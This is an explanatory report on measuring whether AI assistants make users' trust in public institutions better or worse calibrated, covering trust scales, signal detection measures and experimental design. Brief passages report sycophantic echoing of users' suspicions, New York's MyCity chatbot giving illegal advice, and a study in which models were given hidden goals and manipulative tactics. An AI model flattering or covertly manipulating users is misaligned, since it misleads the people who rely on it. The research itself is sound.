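# Measuring whether AI assistants raise or lower users' trust in legitimate institutions

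## Trust in institutions and why AI assistants may affect it

AI assistants answer questions in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot are the most used in the United States. The questions people ask them include whether a vaccine is safe, how an election office counted late ballots, and whether the official inflation figure can be right. A public body has usually already addressed such questions, and someone usually disputes what it said. Users see the assistant's answer alongside the public body's own statement or instead of it, and that answer may make them more or less willing to rely on the body in future. Measuring this effect requires finding out whether trust rose or fell and whether the institution deserved the change.

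### Trust and what deserves it

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on an institution or its statements without checking them. Philosophers disagree about what else it involves, and many separate it from plain reliance, since people rely on chairs and the weather without trusting either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives Katherine Hawley's example of a friend who regularly brings someone lunch. A person who has merely got used to this has no real complaint when the friend doesn't bring it, but can reasonably feel betrayed if the friend had gone along with the plan. Public bodies regularly make such commitments. An election office, for example, undertakes to count every valid ballot, so voters who think it failed to do so will feel wronged.

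Trustworthiness is how much an institution deserves to be relied on, given its competence, honesty and good intent. Trust is the public's attitude toward the institution, so trust and trustworthiness can change independently. Calibrated trust is high where an institution is reliable and low where it is not, and researchers can quantify it.

A legitimate institution is a body that has legal authority to carry out a task and that courts, auditors or voters can hold accountable. This gives it the right to issue official accounts, meaning its version of the facts on matters it is responsible for, but those accounts can still be wrong. For example, a statistics bureau can publish an incorrect jobs figure in good faith, revise it a month later, and remain legitimate throughout.

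The object of trust can also be a single statement (unemployment was 4% in March), a whole official account (the election office's explanation of why the lead changed overnight), or the institution in general. People often trust one of these without trusting another. *Practical trust*, a poll by the Partnership for Public Service, a US nonprofit that works on improving government, found that only 23% of Americans trusted the federal government, yet many of those who mistrusted it were willing to follow its guidance on everyday matters. Part of the reason may be what the question brings to mind. According to the National Academy of Public Administration, most people who hear "the federal government" think of Congress, the President or the Supreme Court, not the agencies that issue guidance. Trust also varies between agencies. The Liberal Patriot's *How Can Government Serve the People When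 So Few Trust It?* cites YouGov polling from early 2026 in which most Americans called the National Park Service (57%) and NASA (52%) trustworthy, but no other federal agency reached half.

A conversation about one jobs figure might change what a user thinks of that figure without changing their trust in the bureau that published it. Or it might also change their beliefs or trust beyond the claim under discussion, which is usually called spillover. A survey with one question about "the government" would probably miss both effects.

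### More trust is the wrong target

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* that people should trust the trustworthy and refuse trust to the rest, which means judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable at a particular task. Sensible people reply "To do what?" when asked whether they trust schoolteachers, because one might trust a teacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. O'Neill calls more trust "a stupid aim", although much public discussion assumes that trust has fallen and that somebody ought to raise it. The people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their savings would have been better off trusting him less.

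O'Neill (2002) argues in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that well-placed trust in a distant agency comes from active inquiry, which means tracing a piece of information to a particular source and checking it. Consulting more sources does not help if they all copied from one another. An AI assistant can help or hinder this inquiry. Users can ask it follow-up questions, which they cannot do with a leaflet. But the replies come from the assistant, not the agency, and an answer that blends five sources into one paragraph can hide which source each claim came from.

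O'Neill is also sceptical of polls about trust. People who tell pollsters they have no faith in hospital consultants still want their operations, and are cross about delays. These patients may have no alternative, and O'Neill grants that behaviour proves little where people can't opt out. Where they can, their behaviour is better evidence of trust than their answers to pollsters.

The political scientist Pippa Norris and two colleagues turned the same idea into a grid. Stoker, Jennings and Norris, in *Is a Crisis of Trust Necessarily a Bad Thing?*, cross whether people trust with whether the institution merits it, which gives four combinations. A town's water company supplies an everyday case of each:

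| | The company is reliable | The company is unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| **The resident trusts it** | Sceptical trust: drinks the tap water after seeing years of clean independent tests | Credulous trust: keeps drinking after failed tests, because "they would tell us" |
| **The resident mistrusts it** | Cynical mistrust: ignores the clean tests, because "they always lie" | Sceptical mistrust: buys bottled water after the company hid a lead problem |

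The two errors are credulous trust and cynical mistrust. (The three authors first wrote "compliant"; "credulous" is Norris's later word.) These errors often come from reflexive deference, which means accepting an official account because of its source, regardless of the evidence, or reflexive scepticism, which means doubting it on the same grounds. Either habit can lead to the right judgement by luck. For example, a resident who believes every water company will be right to trust the local one if it is reliable. A fair test therefore has to present the same person with both reliable and unreliable claims.

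Norris (2022), in *Trust in Government Redux*, used surveys from around 80 societies to compare each country's average trust in government, parliament, parties and the civil service with expert ratings of how well the country is run. In the 43 open societies, those with free expression and alternative sources of information, trust was higher where government was better. In the 35 closed ones, trust was not significantly related to any of six World Bank measures of government quality, and it was higher under more autocratic regimes. Norris offers several explanations: fear of answering honestly, one-sided media, and perhaps a real preference for strong rulers.

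A reviewer of Norris's book on the subject, writing in *In Praise of Skepticism* (2023), objects to the word "credulous" because people who accept the only information available are hardly gullible when the state controls all the media. The objection is a good one because it moves the fault from the person to the supply of information, which now includes AI assistants.

### How an assistant produces an answer

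Suppose a user asks an AI assistant whether last year's official inflation figure was too low. The assistant's answer depends on work its developer did months earlier and on a few seconds of computing.

The developer starts by training a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. These will include the bureau's own reports, newspaper coverage of them, economists' criticisms, and forum posts alleging that the government falsifies the figures. Nobody has labeled most of this text as true or false. The model learns which claims tend to appear, what text tends to surround them, and what tone they tend to be written in.

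Developers next fine-tune the model on human ratings. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the first model until its answers score well. They now also use AI models as raters. If raters reward confident answers, the model's answer on inflation will sound confident. If they reward agreement with the user, the model may echo the suspicion in a user's question.

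The developer then writes standing instructions, often called a system prompt, that the software places before every conversation. Users normally do not see them. They might tell the model to present several views on disputed questions, or to refer voters to their election office. The developer can rewrite them in an afternoon without retraining the model, so the same question may get a different answer a week later.

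Finally, many assistants search the web. The software turns the question into search terms, fetches some pages and gives the model passages from them. The model then writes its answer using these passages and what it learned in training. The passages it receives depend on the search engine's ranking and on whether the bureau's website allows automated visitors.

None of these steps directly measures how reliable the bureau is. Accurate answers tend to earn better ratings when raters can check them, but an ordinary rater cannot easily check disputed official figures.

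### Three places where the answer meets trust

The first way an assistant can affect trust is through the source it follows. If the bureau reports 3% and a private analyst reports 7%, the assistant's answer has to favor one of them. Researchers call a model's tendency to favor certain sources its source preference. A model that always follows the bureau will be right about as often as the bureau is, and will repeat each of its mistakes.

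An assistant's wording can affect trust even when the number stays the same. "Prices rose 3%" presents the figure as a fact. "The bureau reports that prices rose 3%" credits the bureau. "The government claims 3%, though many people dispute this" raises doubt without offering evidence. An answer could also explain how the bureau collects its prices, which would give the user a basis for judging the figure.

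AI assistants may also change whether users visit the source themselves. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified users' messages in 4.30 million conversations from three public collections. Political content, defined broadly enough to include official forms and benefit rules, appeared in 3.9% of them. Most of it consisted of practical requests for information, a draft letter, or help with a document. Zu concludes that assistants now handle questions that people might once have typed into a search engine, looked up on an agency's website, put to another person, or never asked. The size of this shift can only be guessed, because the collections are not random samples of users and cannot show whether someone would otherwise have visited the source.

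A chatbot conversation may not fully replace a visit to an official page. TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?* describes a University of Pennsylvania trial in which a chatbot and standard public health materials about the HPV vaccine raised parents' intention to vaccinate about equally. After 45 days, the effect of the written materials had held up better. The trial measured intention to vaccinate, not trust.

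When an institution runs its own assistant, the assistant's errors appear under the institution's name. New York City launched a chatbot called MyCity in 2023. Gordon (2026), in *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust*, writes that it reportedly told landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers and employers they could take a cut of workers' tips. Both are illegal there, and the chatbot has since gone offline.

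### How many people use chatbots, and how many trust the government

About half of US adults (49%) now use AI chatbots, and 24% use one daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people in February 2026. The share using chatbots was 33% in 2024, though Pew worded the question differently then. The most common use is searching for information (42% of all adults), while 20% seek medical advice and only 13% get news. Pew also found that 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so AI reaches some people who never open a chatbot. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports a survey by the health research organisation KFF in which 29% turned to AI about health at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024.

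Trust in the US federal government is low and has recently fallen. The Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* puts it at 27% in spring 2026, down from 33% a year before. The steepest drop was in trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. In a poll with the de Beaumont Foundation, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2026) found that 50% of adults trust the CDC's health recommendations, down from 77% in spring 2025. The share fell from 80% to 66% for state health departments and from 82% to 70% for local ones. AP-NORC (2026) also found that the share with high trust in federal information about inflation and the cost of living fell from 26% in 2024 to 18% in 2026.

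The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, surveyed 33 of its members and five candidate countries. Across the members, an average of 40% of people reported high or moderately high trust in their national government, and 43% reported low or no trust. People trusted courts, police, local government and the civil service significantly more. The United States did not take part, but the Partnership asked Americans the identical question, and 27% reported high or moderately high trust. That would rank the country 31st out of 39, level with Latvia. Switzerland ranked first, with 62%.

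### Why the two trends do not prove a connection

Trust in the US government has fallen as chatbot use has risen, but the timing does not fit well with chatbots being the cause. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) uses a survey question first asked in 1958 to show that American trust in government has been low for decades, and ChatGPT appeared only in 2022. The share of adults using ChatGPT nearly doubled between 2023 and 2025, from 18% to 34% in Pew's surveys, yet in the spring of 2025 the de Beaumont Foundation described trust in the CDC as relatively stable since the pandemic. Trust has also stabilised recently across the OECD countries after an earlier decline, which we would not expect if chatbots were reducing trust everywhere.

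The collapse of trust in the CDC also has a much more obvious explanation than chatbots. Scientific American reports that between the two Harvard polls, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. fired longtime vaccine scientists, and several senior CDC leaders resigned or said that Kennedy had pushed them out. In the 2025 poll, 44% had already said the new leadership would make them trust federal health recommendations less. Trust also depends heavily on party. *Only 1 in 3 Americans trust the government, survey finds* (Silva, 2025) reported a dramatic rise in trust among Republicans, from 10%, after the presidency changed hands in 2025, while AP-NORC found particularly sharp falls among Democrats by 2026. Chatbots alone seem unlikely to have pushed the two parties in opposite directions just as the White House changed hands.

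Comparing chatbot users with non-users would not show whether chatbots affect trust in institutions. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, and the OECD finds that younger adults are less trusting on average across its countries. Age alone could therefore make chatbot users look less trusting, even if chatbots had no effect.

These polls also don't show whether losing trust was a mistake. If the CDC's advice became less reliable after the firings, some of the people who stopped relying on it were right to, and an assistant that restored their trust would have made their judgement worse. The figures are also compatible with a real effect of AI, because a shift of two or three points in either direction could easily go unnoticed within a fall of 27.

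## Measuring calibrated trust: scales, formulas and a worked example

Deciding whether people trust an agency too much or too little requires a measure of calibrated trust. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) traces the term to John Lee and Katrina See, who applied it to people's confidence in machines. Researchers often infer calibration from satisfaction or preference scores, which are easier to collect. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that they should directly measure whether people follow correct advice and resist incorrect advice. Studies of institutional trust should likewise measure whether people accept correct official statements and resist incorrect ones, but most of the usual instruments don't measure this.

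### The single trust question

The simplest measure is a single question. In the survey behind the OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), people answer "how much do you trust the national government?" on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). The OECD counts 6 to 10 as high or moderately high trust, 5 as neutral, and 0 to 4 as low or no trust. This grouping makes the results easy to report but loses information. The share of people with high or moderately high trust rises when someone moves from 5 to 6, but not when someone moves from 0 to 4. A researcher looking for the small effect of a chatbot conversation should therefore analyse the raw scores.

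Most American pollsters instead ask how much of the time people can trust the government in Washington "to do what is right". In late 2025, 17% chose "just about always" or "most of the time", according to Bell. A few months later, the Partnership for Public Service used the OECD's question and got its figure of 27%. Trust was falling by the Partnership's own measure, so much of the ten-point gap probably comes from the wording and the answer options.

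*Political Trust*, a review of research on the subject, notes that critics also find "do what is right" vague. One respondent may be thinking of honest officials and another of policies they like. *The Skeptical American* (Cook and Gronke, 2004) adds that the lowest answer groups cynics, who expect malice, with sceptics, who are only withholding judgement, so an assistant could turn many cynics into sceptics without changing their answers.

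Researchers can also ask for a probability. Briscese and Grignani (2024), in *Trust in institutions*, registered an experiment on about 1,600 Americans that measures trust both on a rating scale and as a number from 0 to 100. A probability is especially useful when it concerns a specific event because, unlike a trust score of 7 out of 10, it can be checked against what happens. For example, if people say there is a 90% chance that a statistics bureau's next figure will survive revision more or less intact, and about nine in ten such figures do, their trust is well calibrated.

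### Scales for competence, benevolence and integrity

Longer questionnaires break trust into the beliefs behind it. Most of them descend from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, who studied trust between people at work. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, and they named three things about the other person that encourage it:

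- Ability is skill in a particular domain. An analyst may deserve trust with a spreadsheet but not with an important customer.
- Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity is sticking to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable.

These correspond roughly to competence, good intent and honesty, and someone can have some of these qualities without the others. Mayer and colleagues imagine a possible mentor who is highly skilled and known for integrity but has no particular attachment to a junior employee. The employee might well not confess a mistake to this person. People also differ in how readily they trust a party they know nothing about. A study should measure this too, because someone who trusts everybody will tend to trust both the assistant and the agency, and that could be mistaken for an effect of the assistant.

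Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and Eva Knies adapted the three-part model to public bodies in 2017, using statements about a municipality. *Development and validation of the Trust in Government measure (TGM)* adapted several of those statements for a national government, including one that the government "acts in the best interest of citizens". The rewording sometimes shifted the meaning. "The municipality is expert" became a statement that the federal government has enough expertise "to lead the country", which may make respondents think of politicians more than technical staff.

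A study of a statistics bureau would need its own items. These might ask whether the bureau knows how to measure prices (competence), whether it would publish a figure that embarrassed the government (honesty), and whether it tries to produce figures that ordinary people can use (good intent). Researchers should report the three scores separately, because an average can hide changes in them. For example, if an assistant explains that the bureau now collects fewer prices and that the bureau announced this itself, a user might reasonably rate its competence lower and its honesty higher, leaving the average unchanged.

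Even a good scale of this kind records only opinions, so someone can give the bureau top marks on every item when it doesn't deserve them. The OECD describes its survey as a measure of perceptions that complements indicators of how well governments perform.

### What people do

Behavioural measures record whether people act on a statement. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used one to study trust in an AI adviser. Students answered 30 reasoning questions, discussed five of them with the adviser, and answered those five again. The researchers recorded how often students switched to the adviser's answer and compared this with how often they would switch by chance. They assumed that a student who was certain would never switch by chance, and that a student with no confidence would switch half the time.

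In the first experiment, some students had an adviser that argued for the wrong answer in four conversations in a row, and they learned the right answer after each one. They then discussed a fifth question, on which the adviser always disagreed with them, and 61% switched to its answer. When the researchers asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, their average rating was 2.5 out of 7. From the rating alone, the researchers would have concluded that the students had mostly stopped relying on the adviser. The 61% should be discounted somewhat, because the fifth question was one each student had been unsure about, but it was still well above chance.

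The same design would work for a public body. Participants could estimate last year's inflation, see the bureau's figure, and then revise their estimate, and they would be paid for accuracy. How far they move towards the official figure would measure their reliance on it.

Behaviour is also a flawed measure of trust because people often comply without trusting, as O'Neill's hospital patients illustrated. Filing a tax return, for example, reveals almost nothing about trust in the tax office. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who distrusts a colleague but cooperates anyway, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) makes a similar point about technology, which people may use because it is convenient or their employer requires it.

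Checking a source is even harder to interpret. If trust means relying on a statement without checking it, a user who clicks through to the bureau's website is showing less trust. But well-placed trust, in O'Neill's sense, comes from this kind of checking, and a user who never clicks may not care. A count of clicks becomes informative when the researcher knows which statements deserved checking, because users who check the doubtful claims but not the well-supported ones are showing good judgement.

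### Separating good judgement from readiness to believe

A rise in average trust has the same ambiguity. People may have accepted more of the accurate statements, more of the inaccurate ones, or more of both. A researcher can tell these apart by comparing the acceptance rates for accurate and inaccurate statements.

The simplest summary is discernment, the share of accurate statements a person accepts minus the share of inaccurate statements they accept. A person who accepts 70% of accurate statements and 50% of inaccurate ones has a discernment of 20 percentage points.

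Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, goes a step further. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, explain how to apply it to news. Each statement leaves the reader with an impression of how believable it is. Accurate statements seem more believable on average, but the two groups overlap. The reader sets a threshold and accepts whatever falls above it. Accurate statements that the reader accepts are hits, and inaccurate statements that the reader accepts are false alarms. Two formulas then separate the reader's judgement from their threshold:

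Sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Response bias: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average impressions that accurate and inaccurate statements make on the reader. A d′ of 0 means the reader cannot tell them apart. Response bias (c) is the position of the threshold. The reader tends to accept statements when c is negative and to reject them when it is positive.

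The formulas assume that impressions of accurate and inaccurate statements are equally spread out. They break down when someone accepts every statement, because z of 100% is infinite. A standard fix is to replace 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of statements, which gives 99.4% for 80 statements. Some researchers count correctly rejecting a false story as a hit, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so comparing two studies requires checking how each one defines a hit.

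### One hundred official statements

Suppose a researcher collects 100 statements by public bodies, of which 80 are accurate and 20 are not. Without an assistant, a user accepts 70% of the accurate ones and 50% of the inaccurate ones. Since z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.50) is 0, the user's d′ is 0.52 and c is −0.26. Three assistants then change the user's judgement in different ways:

| | Accurate statements accepted | Inaccurate statements accepted | Mean acceptance | Discernment | d′ | c | Correct judgements out of 100 |
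|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 70% | 50% | 66% | 20 points | 0.52 | −0.26 | 66 |
| Deferential assistant | 90% | 80% | 88% | 10 points | 0.44 | −1.06 | 76 |
| Sceptical assistant | 45% | 27% | 41% | 18 points | 0.49 | +0.37 | 51 |
| Discriminating assistant | 85% | 25% | 73% | 60 points | 1.71 | −0.18 | 83 |

Mean acceptance, the closest measure here to an average trust score, rose 22 points with the deferential assistant and 7 with the discriminating one. But the user who talked to the deferential assistant became slightly worse at telling accurate statements from inaccurate ones, while the user who talked to the discriminating assistant became far better at it. The deferential and sceptical assistants mainly changed the user's threshold for accepting statements, leaving mean acceptance far apart (88% and 41%) but sensitivity almost the same.

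Mean acceptance can also stay the same when a user gets better at telling accurate statements from inaccurate ones. Suppose another assistant raised acceptance of accurate statements from 70% to 75% and cut acceptance of inaccurate ones from 50% to 30%. The user would accept four more accurate statements and four fewer inaccurate ones, so mean acceptance would stay at 66%, while d′ would more than double, to 1.20.

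With the deferential assistant, discernment halves from 20 points to 10, but d′ falls only from 0.52 to 0.44. The two measures differ because differences in percentages shrink near 100. If the user had kept a d′ of 0.52 and merely lowered their threshold until they accepted 90% of accurate statements, they would have accepted about 78% of inaccurate ones. Discernment would then have dropped to 12 points with no loss of judgement, so the lower threshold accounts for about 8 of the 10 points lost.

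The last column can be misleading. The deferential assistant raises the number of correct judgements from 66 to 76, even though the user becomes slightly worse at telling accurate statements from inaccurate ones. This happens because 80 of the 100 statements are accurate, so a user who accepted them all without reading them would get 80 right. The gain is still real, because it is sensible to believe a source that is right four times out of five when you can barely tell its accurate statements from its inaccurate ones. But this depends on the source's accuracy. If only 50 of the 100 statements were accurate, the same acceptance rates would give 60 correct judgements without an assistant and 55 with the deferential one.

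Researchers therefore need to report both d′ and c, along with the share of statements that were accurate, because the best threshold depends on that share and on how much harm each kind of error does. Researchers should also test institutions that differ in reliability, because a study of a single institution cannot show whether users accept more statements from the more reliable ones.

One person's score is imprecise when there are only 20 inaccurate statements. The user of the discriminating assistant accepted five of them, but d′ would have been 1.42 if they had accepted seven and 2.07 if they had accepted three. Studies therefore need many participants, or more inaccurate statements than a representative sample would contain.

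### Evidence that the two measures come apart

The difference between judgement and readiness to believe also appears in real data. *Bad News* is an online game meant to help players spot false news. *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* reports that players became better at detecting false news, by about a third of a standard deviation. Their general distrust rose by about the same amount, and their overall ability to tell true from false did not improve significantly. Earlier evaluations had shown players many false items and only a few real ones, so extra suspicion could easily have looked like skill.

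In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, and found a similar side effect. An assistant that constantly warns users to be careful might also lower their trust in accurate official statements.

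Schemer, Tulin and Hameleers (2026), in *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?*, asked 19,037 people in 19 countries to judge claims about Russia's war against Ukraine. People who relied on newspapers had higher sensitivity, but the data cannot show that newspapers sharpen judgement, since people with good judgement may prefer newspapers. Social media use was unrelated to sensitivity but was associated with a more even balance between accepting and rejecting claims, a difference that researchers would miss if they measured only sensitivity.

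A single value of c can also hide partisanship. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) adds a measure of myside bias, the tendency to accept claims that fit one's views and reject those that don't. For example, a voter might have a c of −0.8 for official statements that suit their party and +0.8 for those that don't. The average is 0, which looks balanced. Trust in US agencies changes so sharply with the party in power that any study of them should include both kinds of statement, with accurate and inaccurate examples of each.

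### Deciding which statements are accurate

The example assumed that somebody knew which 80 statements were accurate. In practice, finding this out is the hardest part of the exercise. Researchers need a standard that does not depend on public opinion, because trust can fall even as conditions improve. In Greece, the share of people who tended to trust the government fell to 7% in 2012, at the bottom of an economic depression. Unemployment dropped from 16% in 2020 to 8.5% in 2025, and the government has run budget surpluses, yet the OECD found that trust fell again between 2023 and 2025. The OECD suggests that perceptions may lag behind improvements.

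The most convincing check on an official statement is what happens later. If a port authority announces that a harbour will reopen on Monday, anyone can see on Monday whether it has. Many official statements are harder to check. Jones and colleagues note that feedback often comes late, that outcomes have several causes, and that some historical and political questions never get a decisive answer. Even when an agency correctly gives a 90% chance of rain, the day will be dry one time in ten, so researchers have to score many such forecasts together. Warnings are even harder to score, because a health agency that predicts an epidemic may prompt the precautions that prevent it.

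Researchers can measure a statistical agency's accuracy by comparing its first estimates with its later revisions. In August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of the jobs added in May from 144,000 to 19,000, and in June from 147,000 to 14,000. President Trump called the figures rigged and fired the head of the bureau the same day. The bureau routinely revises its figures as late replies from employers come in. Both first estimates count as accurate if the researcher allows a margin of 150,000 jobs, but not if the margin is 100,000, so the researcher has to fix the margin before seeing the results. The comparison also cannot reveal an error that affects both figures, since both come from the same bureau, and it would give a perfect score to a bureau that never revised its estimates.

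Audits and courts provide an outside check on an institution's statements. After the 2020 presidential election, Georgia's counties recounted about five million paper ballots by hand. The recount confirmed that Joe Biden had won the state, but it also found more than 2,500 ballots in Floyd County that officials had missed. The statement that Biden won Georgia was therefore accurate, while a statement that the first count had included every ballot would have been inaccurate. For this reason, accuracy labels should apply to individual statements rather than to the election office as a whole.

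Court rulings need more care than recounts. A judge may dismiss a case because the plaintiff had no right to bring it, which leaves the facts undecided. Even when a court does consider the facts, a failure to prove fraud is weaker evidence than proof that none occurred. Auditors and courts tend to look where something already seems wrong, so a set of statements drawn from their findings will make institutions look less reliable than they are. Auditors and courts are also public institutions, so a user who thinks the election office is corrupt may think the same of the judge and not accept the ruling as a neutral test.

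Expert consensus covers far more statements, including most of medicine. But the experts may have trained with, advised or worked for the agency, in which case their agreement is not independent evidence. The consensus can also be wrong. In March 2020 the World Health Organization announced on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne, but it later accepted that the virus spreads through the air. A researcher who judged accuracy by the organization's position that spring would have recorded people who doubted it as rejecting an accurate statement.

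Errors in labelling statements as accurate or inaccurate distort d′. In the earlier example, the user of the discriminating assistant accepts 85% of accurate statements and 25% of inaccurate ones. If five of the 20 statements the researcher labelled inaccurate were in fact accurate, the user would accept most of those five, so their measured false-alarm rate would rise from 25% to 40% and their d′ would fall from 1.71 to 1.29. The researcher would then underestimate the user's discernment because of the labelling errors. Biased labelling does more harm than careless labelling. If researchers label a statement accurate whenever the agency still stands by it, they will measure deference to the agency instead of discernment.

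The safest approach is to score only statements on which at least two independent yardsticks agree, and to report acceptance of the rest separately. This excludes much of the contested official information that people most want help with, and the statements that remain may be easy to judge. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries, found that people rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. But fact-checkers had already debunked the false news in those studies. People may do much worse with a disputed official figure, where both sides can cite an economist.

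### Disputes that have no accuracy score

The test can include only official statements that evidence can support or refute, such as "The vaccine cut hospital admissions by half." It cannot include "Hospitals should require staff to have the vaccine," because that also depends on how someone weighs individual choice against the protection of patients. Two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about it, so neither accepting nor rejecting the statement counts as a hit.

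Official accounts often combine facts and values in one sentence. When a water company says that tap water is safe, it is reporting a measurement (the amount of lead) and judging how much risk is acceptable. A researcher can score whether the lead was below the legal limit, but whether that limit is strict enough is partly a question of values. A user who accepts the measurement but wants a stricter limit has not made an error.

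Trustworthiness itself also depends partly on values. Under Mayer and colleagues' definition, an institution has integrity only if it follows principles that the person judging it finds acceptable. If a central bank openly puts low inflation ahead of employment, a saver and a worker who has lost their job may agree that the bank is competent and truthful but disagree about whether it deserves their trust. Because they disagree about values, no formula can determine which of them is better calibrated.

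In these disputes, researchers can still test whether a user knows what the agency said and can tell its factual claims from its value judgements, since both questions have correct answers. They can also record how far a conversation moved the user's opinion of the policy, but they should not call a move in either direction an improvement.

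## Designing a study that isolates the assistant's effect

A user's trust in the statistics bureau may rise after they ask an assistant about inflation. The answer could have caused this, but so could a news story, ten minutes of thinking about prices, or answering the same survey question twice. A randomised experiment can separate these causes. Researchers randomly choose who talks to the assistant, so on average the groups should be alike in every other way.

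A sound experiment on the bureau would go like this:

1. Participants rate the bureau and judge a mixture of accurate and inaccurate official statements.
2. About a week later, a computer randomly assigns each of them to the assistant or to a comparison group.
3. The assistant group asks about a disputed inflation figure, while the comparison groups spend about as long on another task.
4. Everyone immediately rates the bureau again and judges a fresh set of statements.
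5. Everyone does so once more several weeks later.

Researchers should publish their main outcome and method of analysis beforehand. With three trust scores, two measures of judgement and four comparison groups, a study has 20 possible results. On average, one of them will look statistically significant by chance even if the assistant does nothing.

### What each comparison group isolates

Each comparison group answers a different question:

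| Comparison group | What it shares with the assistant group | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant chat | A chatbot, the time spent, the survey questions | The effect of discussing the figure with the assistant |
| Static fact sheet | The main facts | The effect of getting those facts through a conversation |
| The bureau's own page | The topic | The effect of asking the assistant instead of the bureau |
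| Web search | The topic and a free choice of what to ask | The effect of asking the assistant instead of searching |

A control group that has an irrelevant chat also keeps researchers from mistaking regression to the mean for an effect of the assistant. People who give an extreme answer partly by accident tend to give a more moderate one next time, even without treatment. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied people who rated their belief in a conspiracy theory at 50 or more out of 100, so some of those ratings would probably have fallen anyway. Their second experiment therefore included a group that chatted about cats and dogs, firefighters, or experiences with the American medical system. The last two topics would be poor choices for a study of trust in institutions, because chatting about them might change that trust.

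A fact sheet never matches a conversation perfectly, because the assistant picks facts to suit the user. Costello, Pennycook and Rand addressed this by giving some participants a single message that the AI had written for them. The message still reduced their belief, so most of the effect did not depend on a back-and-forth conversation.

The choice of comparison can change a study's conclusion. In the University of Pennsylvania trial reported in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.48 standard deviations compared with no message, but it did only about as well as government health pages. Without the government pages as a comparison, the chatbot would have looked like a clear improvement on existing practice.

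Whether an assistant raises or lowers trust can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose the assistant raises trust in the bureau by 4 points compared with an irrelevant chat, and the bureau's own page raises it by 6. The assistant then increases trust among people who would never have looked the figure up, but leaves people who would have read the page 2 points less trusting than if they had read it.

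Many users would otherwise have searched the web, so a search group is the most realistic comparison. It is also the hardest to interpret, because each participant reads something different. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), an experiment in three countries, compared a chatbot with static text and with links. Both give the researcher more control over what people see than a web search does.

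### Assistants told to persuade and assistants left alone

Researchers can tell an assistant to defend the bureau to measure how far a developer or government could shift trust if it wanted to. If they want to know what happens when people simply ask questions, they need to test the assistant at its default settings, because a large effect from an assistant told to defend the bureau is only weak evidence of the effect's size without that instruction.

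The names of experimental conditions can obscure this difference. In Sehgal and colleagues' study, "default" described the chatbot's writing style, and its instructions still told it to encourage vaccination. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people, gave the model a hidden goal in both chat conditions. The researchers told it to use manipulative tactics in one condition but not in the other, which they call "non-explicit steering". The comparison group read cards that also favoured one side, so the study measures what an AI with a goal adds to one-sided information.

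Telling an assistant to inform people does not make it neutral either. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand tried this in one condition, the AI supplied facts and counterarguments against conspiracy theories, and belief in them still fell substantially.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) came closer to ordinary use. In the study, 4,088 Americans either discussed policy proposals with one of six popular models or chatted with it about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade. Participants' views on the proposals still moved, though less than in earlier studies that instructed the AI to persuade.

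Even that setup differed somewhat from the product people use at home, because the researchers chose the topics and supplied an opening message, which participants could edit. Researchers who use a model's programming interface also usually bypass the consumer app's standing instructions and memory of earlier chats. A study of default behaviour should use the app or copy its settings as closely as possible.

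### What can spoil the comparison

Participants may guess the purpose of the study and give the answers they think the researchers want. Asking about trust a week before the conversation, as Sehgal and colleagues did with vaccination, makes the connection between the two less obvious. The problem may be smaller than many researchers fear. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) told some of their 2,252 participants the hypothesis and found no evidence that this changed their behaviour. But none of the three experiments concerned trust in institutions, so a study of the bureau could still ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about.

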